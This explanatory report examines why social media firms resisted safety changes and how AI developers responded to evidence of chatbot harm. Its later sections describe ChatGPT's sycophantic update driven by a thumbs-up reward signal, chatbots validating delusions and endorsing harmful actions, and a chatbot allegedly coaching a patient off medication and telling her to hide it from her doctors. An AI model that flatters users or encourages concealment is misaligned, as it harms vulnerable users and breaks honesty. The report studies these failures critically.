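In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two companies, Alpha and Beta, each earn $100 million a year from teenagers and are considering closing their feeds to them at night. The change costs a company $4 million in advertising, because some teenagers go to sleep instead, but saves it $10 million in lawsuits and bad publicity. If only one company makes the change, $15 million of its business moves to the other.

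The table gives Alpha's earnings in millions of dollars. The last column shows those earnings if a law fined any company $20 million a year for leaving its feed open.

| Alpha | Beta | Alpha earns, no law | Alpha earns, with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes at night | Closes at night | 106 | 106 |
| Closes at night | Stays open | 91 | 91 |
| Stays open | Closes at night | 115 | 95 |
| Stays open | Stays open | 100 | 80 |

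Without the law, Alpha earns more by staying open, whether Beta closes ($115 million against $106 million) or stays open ($100 million against $91 million). Beta faces the same choice, so both stay open and earn $100 million each, although each would earn $106 million if both closed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to close wouldn't solve it, because either company could gain $9 million by breaking its word. With the law, Alpha earns more by closing, whatever Beta does, and both companies end up better off than before.

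The result depends on three quantities. Let b be what the change saves a company, c the business it would lose even if every rival did the same, and s the business that moves to rivals if it acts alone. The company acts alone if b − c is greater than s, and it gains from a rule for everyone if b − c is greater than zero. Competition therefore explains a refusal only when

0 < b − c < s

In the example, b − c is 6 and s is 15. If few teenagers would switch apps and s were only 5, Alpha would close its feed without waiting for Beta. If Alpha's managers looked only at engagement and ignored the savings, b would be zero for them. They would then refuse to close the feed even if Beta didn't exist, and they would oppose the law.

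### Fear of losing teenagers

Facebook and Instagram worried about losing young users to Snapchat and TikTok. The New York Times quoted an Instagram strategy memo from 2020: "If we lose the teen foothold in the U.S. we lose the pipeline". The Verge reported in October 2021 that the number of American teenagers using the Facebook app had dropped by 13 per cent since 2019, and that staff expected it to drop by another 45 per cent within two years. These documents show that the worry existed, but not that it determined what happened to any particular safety proposal.

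The history of private accounts fits the competitive explanation well, at least at first. Plaintiffs claim that Instagram held back from making teenagers' accounts private by default in 2020 after its growth team predicted a loss of teenage users. In January 2021 TikTok made the accounts of all users under 16 private by default. Instagram did the same for new accounts in July, and in August YouTube announced that uploads by users under 18 would be private by default. A British code on children's data, which applied to all of these services, came into full force that September. Instagram and YouTube thus followed TikTok within months, when a common rule was close. All three companies applied the changes outside Britain too.

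Instagram left teenagers' existing accounts public until September 2024, more than three years after TikTok changed its own. Competition from TikTok can't explain that part of the delay.

Competition also does little to explain why Instagram shelved Project Daisy, its test of hidden like counts. No rival hid its likes during the test, so the results measured what Instagram would lose by acting alone (c + s in the notation above). Revenue dipped. If teenagers had been leaving for Snapchat, their time on Instagram should also have fallen, but there was no measurable drop. The test can't rule out a slower loss, because friends may take longer than six weeks to move to another app.

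### The terms tied to rivals

The August settlement is more informative than the memos because Meta attached money to its claim. The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) reports that if rivals adopt equivalent commitments, the night block on Meta's feeds will lengthen from six hours to nine (10 p.m. to 7 a.m.). It also reports that teenagers will then be limited to one hour a day on each app, within the existing two-hour limit across Meta's apps. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour a day, while one who divides the two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook would be affected only by the longer night block.

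Accounts differ on which companies the conditions cover. Meta names only YouTube and TikTok. Each would have to adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and pay a sum matching Meta's contingent payment. Half of Meta's contingent payment depends on each company. Gioino's (2026) *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’* notes that Connecticut's attorney general also lists Snapchat. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* calculates from the settlement's payment table that the contingent part is $502 million a year for ten years.

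So Meta pays more if its rivals are restricted too, which it says it wants. This makes sense if the company expects to lose teenagers to those rivals if they stay unrestricted. According to Politis' *Meta Settlement Ties Bigger Payout to Rivals' Cooperation*, the New York Times read the clause as a way to stop competitors gaining an advantage.

Alternatively, Meta may not expect to make the contingent payments. The Daily Journal reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether anything would trigger them, because the other companies were not parties to the case. The lawyers replied that states were suing those companies or pursuing legislation. Jess Nall, a litigator who defends technology companies, gave Gioino another motive. Meta has long argued that plaintiffs can't prove causation because teenagers use several platforms, and a settlement that treats the harm as an industry problem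 fits that defence.

The clause gives TikTok and YouTube no reason to join, and if they stay out, they may gain some of the evening use that Instagram loses. The pressure to join has to come from the states, which now have an extra $5 billion to collect. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this "a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors" and has found no precedent for it. In the example, Meta is paying the states to supply the law in the last column.

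Gioino contrasts the clause with the 1998 settlement between US states and tobacco companies, which reduced the companies' payments if they lost market share to firms that had not signed. She says Meta's clause does the reverse, but their effects seem rather alike to me.

Under both the tobacco and Meta agreements, a company that signs pays less while its rivals remain unsigned, and the states gain by pursuing those rivals. The main difference is that a tobacco company had to lose market share to qualify for the reduction, whereas Meta keeps its discount even if it loses no teenage users.

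TikTok settled with Alabama about a month after Meta's deal. Keller reports that TikTok pays $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. TikTok copied some of Meta's language, but she judges its product commitments "pretty weak compared to Meta's". If other states accept similar terms, TikTok may face new restrictions that are still weaker than Meta's. Meta's extra payment requires "substantively equivalent obligations", according to Bansal and Hendrix, so the states and Meta could dispute whether a weaker settlement counts.

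Meta's conditional offer is also narrow, covering only hours of use. Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* reports that the deal leaves personalised recommendations and targeted advertising in place. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, argue that Meta could benefit from pushing rivals into the same rules while keeping its core recommendation business largely intact. If fear of rivals were the only obstacle to changing recommendations, Meta could have offered to change those conditionally too. The states may not have asked for this, so its absence at most suggests that there were other obstacles.

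### Too little competition, or too much?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead blamed Meta's conduct on too little competition. It sued in 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC's competition director, Daniel Guarnera, said Meta had kept its position "by buying its most significant competitive threats", according to Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*. On this theory, a company can treat its users worse when they have no alternative.

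In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta held no monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube compete with it. Gulf News' *Monopoly case* reports that Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time on friends' content. Most of the rest went to video much like TikTok's. The FTC appealed in January 2026. Meta replied in August that friends' posts made up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

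In the ruling, Boasberg found that people treat these apps as substitutes, which supports one part of the competitive account. He relied partly on occasions when an app became unavailable and users turned to the others, such as India's ban on TikTok. Those occasions are good evidence about the effect of a night block, which makes an app unavailable for some hours. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of hiding like counts or changing the ranking, which most users might not notice.

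A finding about the market in 2025 also can't establish how much competition Facebook faced in 2017, whatever the appeals court decides. An FTC official complained to the news agency AFP that Boasberg had looked only at the market at the time of the trial. TikTok launched in the United States in August 2018, after Zuckerberg had weakened "Sparing Sharing," a proposal to reduce the influence of hyperactive accounts.

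The regulator's theory and Meta's can both be partly right. Competition pushes companies to improve what users notice and want. It does little to reduce harm to other people, since hardly anyone leaves Facebook because a stranger believed a false story there. It may increase harm where users find a feature hard to resist. Competition can also reward safety that parents can see, as Meta evidently believes. Gioino reports that Meta has run more than 3,500 television commercials promoting Teen Accounts since November 2025. Meta resumed the campaign as jury selection began, however, so it may also have been trying to reach potential jurors.

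Myanmar is the clearest evidence against the claim that competition keeps companies from making their products safer. Facebook had hardly any competition there, so hiring reviewers who spoke Burmese would not have driven users to a rival, yet it was slow to hire them. The FTC's theory and the simpler explanation that Myanmar brought in little revenue both fit this case better.

### What TikTok, Snap and YouTube did with their findings

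If competition traps every platform, Meta's rivals should also have refused changes that their own staff knew would help. There is less evidence about them than about Meta. Snap and TikTok settled Kaley's Los Angeles case before trial, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026), and most public information about the two companies comes from complaints by states.

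TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18 in March 2023. It was on by default, but teenagers could enter a passcode and continue. In October 2024 NPR and Kentucky Public Radio read passages that Kentucky had failed to redact properly in its lawsuit against TikTok. According to those passages, the limit reduced teenagers' average use in TikTok's tests from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and the complaint alleges that the company's first measure of success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

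TikTok said the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. If the test figures are right, though, its limit was cosmetic, because it had almost no effect on the use it was meant to limit. This also shows why the word "equivalent" matters in Meta's settlement. TikTok could say it already had a one-hour limit, but only a parent can lift Meta's.

TikTok's choice doesn't settle whether competition was responsible. A company that feared losing users to rivals would avoid an effective limit, but so would one that simply wanted people to watch more. The project manager's remark fits the second explanation slightly better because it describes a goal rather than a fear.

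New Mexico's lawsuit against Snap concerns a different kind of failure. According to internal messages from 2022 that the state quotes, Snap was receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more. An employee wrote that "by design, over 90% of account-level reports are ignored today". Snap replied that the state had misrepresented its internal documents. If the claim is accurate, competition for users is a poor excuse, because investigating blackmailers would not have driven users to Instagram. It would have meant paying staff to investigate, which may have been harder for Snap than for its much larger rivals.

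YouTube rejected a change and later made it. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer who left in 2016, had proposed that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules, and that the company had refused. From 2012 to 2016, YouTube had pursued a target of a billion hours of viewing a day. In January 2019 it announced a similar policy without waiting for Facebook or other rivals, and it later reported that US viewing of such videos through recommendations had fallen by 70 per cent on average. If YouTube's own measurement is accurate, the policy worked. YouTube still had rivals in 2019, but it had reached its viewing target and faced much more criticism from the public and advertisers.

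### Explanations that need no rival

An engagement target can block a fix even in a company with no competitors. A monopolist that sells ads loses money when a user closes the app to read a book. The reported reasons for limiting the reshare change and weakening the "bad for the world" model were MSI and sessions, with no mention of a rival. Managers might have cared about those numbers partly because of rivals, but they would have had reason to care even without any.

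Bonuses can give employees a personal interest in meeting such a target. Facebook had long based bonuses partly on growth and engagement, but in February 2019 Zuckerberg told staff that they would also depend on progress on social issues. The refusals of 2020 came after that change, so bonuses were probably not the main obstacle, unless the new criteria had little weight. The older priorities may have persisted out of habit. According to Texas Public Radio, Arturo Béjar testified in August 2026 that the company's culture was obsessed with increasing user numbers.

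Zuckerberg also controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so investors can't remove him for accepting a costly safety change. That makes it harder to blame the market for his decisions. He was also willing to give up engagement when he thought it would help the company in the long run. In January 2018, he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had reduced time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day.

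The dispute over cosmetic surgery filters shows how much one person's judgment could matter. Zuckerberg allegedly overruled Mosseri, though both faced the same rivals. Meta's defence is that every major platform has filters, but that competitive pressure doesn't explain why the two men disagreed.

Fear of political criticism explains a separate group of refusals, including the reported veto of correction notices about false news and Rosen's alleged refusal to study false claims about the 2020 election. Losing users to a rival was not the reported concern in either case, though a rule requiring every platform to send correction notices might have shielded Facebook from some of the criticism.

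Competition is therefore most convincing as an explanation for how platforms handled changes that noticeably restrict teenagers, such as time limits, night blocks and private accounts. It is a weak explanation for how they handled hidden likes and the weight given to angry reactions, which Facebook eventually cut to zero without any loss of activity. It explains almost nothing about language coverage in Myanmar or the political vetoes.

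### How to tell the explanations apart

The settlement makes it possible to measure how many teenagers switch. Meta's new limits apply in the participating states but not in Florida. Researchers could track how long teenagers in both places spend on Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat before and after the limits take effect. If time on the other apps rises where Instagram is restricted, s is large and Meta's claim is right. If teenagers mostly spend less time on their phones instead, the lost business is c, which Meta would lose even if every rival joined. Florida has its own law on children's accounts, and TikTok has separate duties in Alabama, so researchers would have to choose their comparisons carefully.

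An ordinary A/B test can show that people opened Instagram less, but not what they did instead. Companies could have measured that years ago by recruiting volunteers who agreed to share their total time on each app. Meta, for example, could then have distinguished users who switched to TikTok from users who spent less time on apps overall.

Lobbying provides another test, because a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds everyone. In January 2024, Snap endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would have imposed duties on all large platforms. Meta did not endorse it, and still campaigns for a law that would require app stores to verify users' ages, which would apply to every platform but leave much of the work to Apple and Google.

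In November 2024 NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block a California law requiring parental consent before any platform gives a minor an addictive feed. Its free-speech objections may be sincere, and civil liberties groups that run no feeds have raised similar ones against such laws. But the law would have restricted the companies' rivals too, so if the companies had expected to gain from that, they would have had a commercial reason not to oppose it. Their opposition suggests that they would lose more than they gained from changing personalised feeds, and would refuse the change even without a rival.

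## How AI developers have responded to evidence that chatbots harm users

Chatbots are the AI products most like a social feed, because huge numbers of people use them every day and the companies can measure whether they come back. OpenAI took about four days to start withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, while Facebook took 14 months to remove the extra weight it gave angry reactions after its staff first proposed doing so. But OpenAI's withdrawal dealt with only the most obvious part of the problem. Most of what developers later did for children and people in crisis followed a lawsuit or a news report, and few of the changes have published measurements of their effect on users.

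### The update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company adjusts the model behind ChatGPT, partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them on qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each signal has a weight, as predicted comments and shares do in a social media feed. For an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

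A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful. But people also like praise, and a model rewarded for pleasing them may become sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose a user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal, and the signals give an honest answer and a flattering one these invented scores.

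| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 0% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This will probably fail" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| "This has potential" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher once thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have more than 37.5 per cent of the weight. OpenAI has not published the weights it actually used. It believes that several changes, each good when looked at separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

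The update then went through OpenAI's version of a launch review. It did well on prepared test prompts. In an A/B test, users preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Four employees described the daily-use result to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), whose New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on more than 40 current and former staff.

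OpenAI wrote that some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in that testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results, but then those results left out the most important thing the testers had noticed.

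OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy and its rival Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it measured whether users liked the answers. Training had just shaped those answers to please users, so a good result was almost guaranteed whether or not the advice was good.

Managers relied on the A/B results, and the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd praise, and one who jokingly asked about the soggy cereal café was told it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

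In its fuller account on 2 May, the company said the launch was "the wrong call" and admitted that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results looked good. Few of the Facebook cases include a comparable admission or commitment.

The rollback was fast and applied to everyone, but it is hard to call it a fix, because it returned users to a model that OpenAI already knew had a milder form of the same fault. The company restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman, the company's chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because the March update had improved the model at mathematics, science and coding.

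### The weight given to daily use

OpenAI did not always care how often people used its products. When Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, brought in an audience measurement company in early 2023, some colleagues couldn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company also tracks how many users return, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Many surely do, such as someone who returns every day for help with spreadsheets. But a person who returns every day because the chatbot confirms a delusion raises the return rate just as much.

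The pressure grew after OpenAI made the product safer. GPT-5, the default model from August 2025, validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and some users found it cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

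That looks much like the engagement targets that blocked or weakened changes to Facebook's feed. But OpenAI had already shipped the safer model and did not withdraw it. Instead, it let users choose a friendlier personality, after Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Only tests of the friendlier settings could show whether they brought back some of the old risk.

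OpenAI also had early warnings. In 2020 its staff argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

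### What studies of emotional use found

In 2024, OpenAI began its first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being, after testers of a new voice mode started thanking the chatbot and saying they would miss it. Its safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and published the results in March 2025. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and ran an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month.

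The researchers randomly assigned those people to use text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. The voice mode, which had prompted the study, made little difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But the researchers hadn't assigned them to use it more, so, as with Instagram's surveys of teenagers, loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the other way around.

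OpenAI published its study of emotional reliance a month before the April update, but the study had no bearing on the launch. The company acknowledged that its research on the subject had not become part of the deployment process. Because OpenAI published the work, this is closer to inaction than to suppression, although the delay was short.

Experiments on sycophancy partly avoid the problem of telling cause from effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or hurting someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right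 and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

These experiments covered one conversation and people's stated intentions, so they provide little evidence about months of use. But the last result is a problem for launch reviews, because an A/B test that uses return visits as its measure of success will tend to favour the version that gives people worse advice about their quarrels.

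Anthropic found a similar preference in ordinary use. In January 2026 it published *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Examples included confirming a conspiracy theory or drafting a message to a partner that the user then sent word for word. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. Users tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others, and these conversations became more common over the period studied.

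An automated system classified the conversations by their potential for harm, since the researchers couldn't observe users' lives outside the chats. Even so, two very different methods both suggest that users' approval is a bad guide to whether a chatbot is doing them good in the cases that matter most.

### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people showed signs of serious trouble in their conversations each week. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a sample analysed after GPT-5's release indicated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimated in its post that 0.15 per cent of users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, these percentages come to about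 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. In a population that large, many people are psychotic or suicidal in any week, and some will talk to a chatbot about it. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who don't use a chatbot.

Detection is difficult too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 of every million users have signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag 630 people correctly and 999 by mistake. Largely for this reason, OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its figures significantly. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that the company might instead be understating the risk, because studies have suggested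 that 5 to 15 per cent of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

OpenAI published the estimates with an update to GPT-5. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that more than 170 mental health experts had helped with the update, and that answers falling short of the desired behaviour had decreased by 65 to 80 per cent. The company also released the model's scores from before and after the update.

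| Test prompts about | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% acceptable | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 51% | 98% |

The first two rows come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* and the third from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which cautions that the error rates are not representative of ordinary traffic. The improvement is large, but the August column shows results for GPT-5, which OpenAI had introduced as safer than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said GPT-5 had cut poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25 per cent, yet on this evidence it still failed nearly three-quarters of the later tests on psychosis.

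In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and giving specific advice, but still missed harmful patterns that emerged over many messages. That weakness matters because the worst reported cases involved weeks or months of conversation. OpenAI had conceded in August, after the first wrongful-death lawsuit, that its safeguards could "degrade" in long exchanges.

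OpenAI has since tried to address this with "safety summaries", which carry information about earlier warning signs into later conversations. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. If that holds, the summaries don't make the chatbot less popular, so adding them is an easier decision for the company than making the chatbot less flattering.

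Together, GPT-5 and its October update come closer to a fix than anything else OpenAI did in 2025. They applied by default, and the company measured their effect on what the chatbot wrote. Their effect on people remains unmeasured. Repeating the October estimates of the share of users in crisis, with the same method, would be a start, although a lower share could also mean that those users had stopped using the chatbot.

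### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the app, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many of them complained. Some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI withdrew the model on 13 February 2026. It had announced two weeks earlier that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February, the day before OpenAI's delayed withdrawal of GPT-4o. In a lawsuit, her parents claim that the model designed a schedule for stopping her seizure medication over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The claims are unproven. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that it had discontinued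 the model.

Keeping GPT-4o was defensible, because adults wanted it and were paying for it, and taking away something that a lonely person depends on can also do harm. But the people most attached to it were plausibly also the ones most at risk from it. Bringing it back for them in August left the safer default in place for everyone except the group that needed it most. The eventual withdrawal was permanent and applied to all users of the app, but it does not count as a fix because no one measured what happened to them afterwards.

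### Protections for children and teenagers

Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, faced the first prominent lawsuit over a chatbot and a child's death. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide following months of conversations with one of the app's characters. The company added a separate model for teenagers and a notice about time spent. A year later, citing news reports and questions from regulators, it barred users under 18 from open-ended chat, effective 25 November 2025.

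That ban was the most drastic measure any large chatbot company had taken. It was on by default, and the company gave up users it estimated at less than a tenth of its audience. Like every age rule, the ban depends on knowing who is under 18. The company has not published any measure of how much harm it prevented.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, called the examples erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It then said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers. In January 2026, shortly before the trial in New Mexico, it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters.

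Internal messages that New Mexico filed in court suggest that some staff had wanted to act earlier. According to Reuters, employees pushed in 2024 to let parents switch the chatbots off, and one wrote that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta said the state had cherry-picked the documents. If the message is accurate, Meta repeated the pattern of the cosmetic surgery filters, in which staff recommended a protection and the chief executive declined it. The pause applied by default, but Meta described it as temporary.

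OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued the company over his suicide. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and may receive an alert in some dangerous situations. These controls don't protect teenagers whose parents haven't set them up. In January 2026 OpenAI added software that estimates a user's age from signals such as conversation topics and hours of activity, so that protections could apply without a parent having to turn them on.

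OpenAI then launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says that the company places users in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Teenagers can't switch off the filter for sensitive content. OpenAI also instructed the model not to use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

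The Youth AI Safety Institute, a research group at Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts before the launch, in July and early August, and repeated the same prompts afterwards. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) is therefore the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. The institute gave the product its worst rating, "unacceptable risk", although it found that the product continued to refuse explicit sexual roleplay.

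The most surprising result was that ChatGPT referred testers to help in crises less often after the launch. Three child psychiatrists had judged that 201 of the institute's mental health prompts called for such a referral. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33 per cent of these before the launch and 23 per cent after it. Mentions of a doctor or other professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. If testers ran each prompt once in each round, chance alone would produce a hotline gap that wide only about one time in 40.

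A hotline number isn't always the best answer, and psychiatrists had praised GPT-5 in 2025 for giving specific advice instead of a generic referral. The institute also found some excellent replies, including one in which ChatGPT recognised signs of physical danger from an eating disorder and advised the tester to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. But better advice can't explain the whole result, because more than a quarter of the prompts that warranted a referral got none after the launch.

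Parental alerts also did badly. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI replied that notifications can take a few hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that a technical fault may have caused delays. The institute, which is partly funded by the OpenAI Foundation, said it had confirmed with the company beforehand that the features were fully live, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

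Age prediction may be the weakest part. Over many days of testing, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI has a reason not to rely on one statement, since an adult could say the same thing as a joke. But Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media complained in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that the company had published no error rates. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how many teenagers the default covers. Torney also recalled reports that OpenAI had held back erotic conversations for adults partly because its software missed too many teenagers. In that case, an unwelcome test result apparently did stop a launch.

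### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman said in 2024 that he saw advertising as a last resort for OpenAI. In February 2026 the company began testing ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription. It promised that ads would not influence answers, appear beside sensitive subjects such as mental health, or be shown to users it knew or believed to be under 18. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

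Ads give a chatbot company a financial reason to prolong conversations. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten messages or a thousand, and each message adds to the company's computing costs, so the company gains from being useful enough that the subscriber renews. Once ads appear beside the answers, more messages create more places to show them, as more scrolling does on Instagram. OpenAI could still choose not to pursue that revenue.

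Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as it began testing ads, argued in the New York Times that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. She expected the first ads to respect OpenAI's promises but worried about what would follow once the company depended on the income. There is no published evidence that advertising has changed how ChatGPT responds to people. OpenAI made its promises before any lawsuit about ads, which counts in its favour, but they concern future conduct, so it is too early to call them a fix or a patch.

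### Sorting the responses

| Response | On by default? | Effect measured? | What came first | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Yes | None published | Complaints from users | Partial remedy; an older sycophantic version returned |
| GPT-5 and its October 2025 update | Yes | On answers, not on users | News reports; the Raine lawsuit before the update | Closest to a fix |
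| ChatGPT parental controls, September 2025 | No | Alerts failed in outside tests | Raine lawsuit | Patch |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Yes | None published | Lawsuits and news reports | Strong default, not yet a demonstrated fix |
| Meta's pause on AI characters for teenagers, January 2026 | Yes | None published | Reuters report; New Mexico lawsuit | Patch, because temporary |
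| Retirement of GPT-4o, February 2026 | Yes | None published | Lawsuits | Lasting, not yet a demonstrated fix |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Yes, if the system knows the user's age | Mixed in outside tests, with fewer crisis referrals | Lawsuits | Not a fix so far |

None of these cases is known to involve suppression, though outsiders have seen far fewer internal documents from AI developers than from Meta. The timing doesn't prove that lawsuits caused the changes, since OpenAI was already working on some of them and a model takes months to train. But a company that released products in steps to find harm early should have more entries in the fourth column that begin with its own research.

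### The lawsuits over deaths and self-harm

Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. A federal judge had earlier refused to dismiss Garcia's case and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The settlement meant no jury would decide whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

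Most of the remaining claims concern OpenAI. In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 of them, whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the original coordination request are wrongful-death claims over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The proceeding was still at an early stage in August, when MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the judge had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers.

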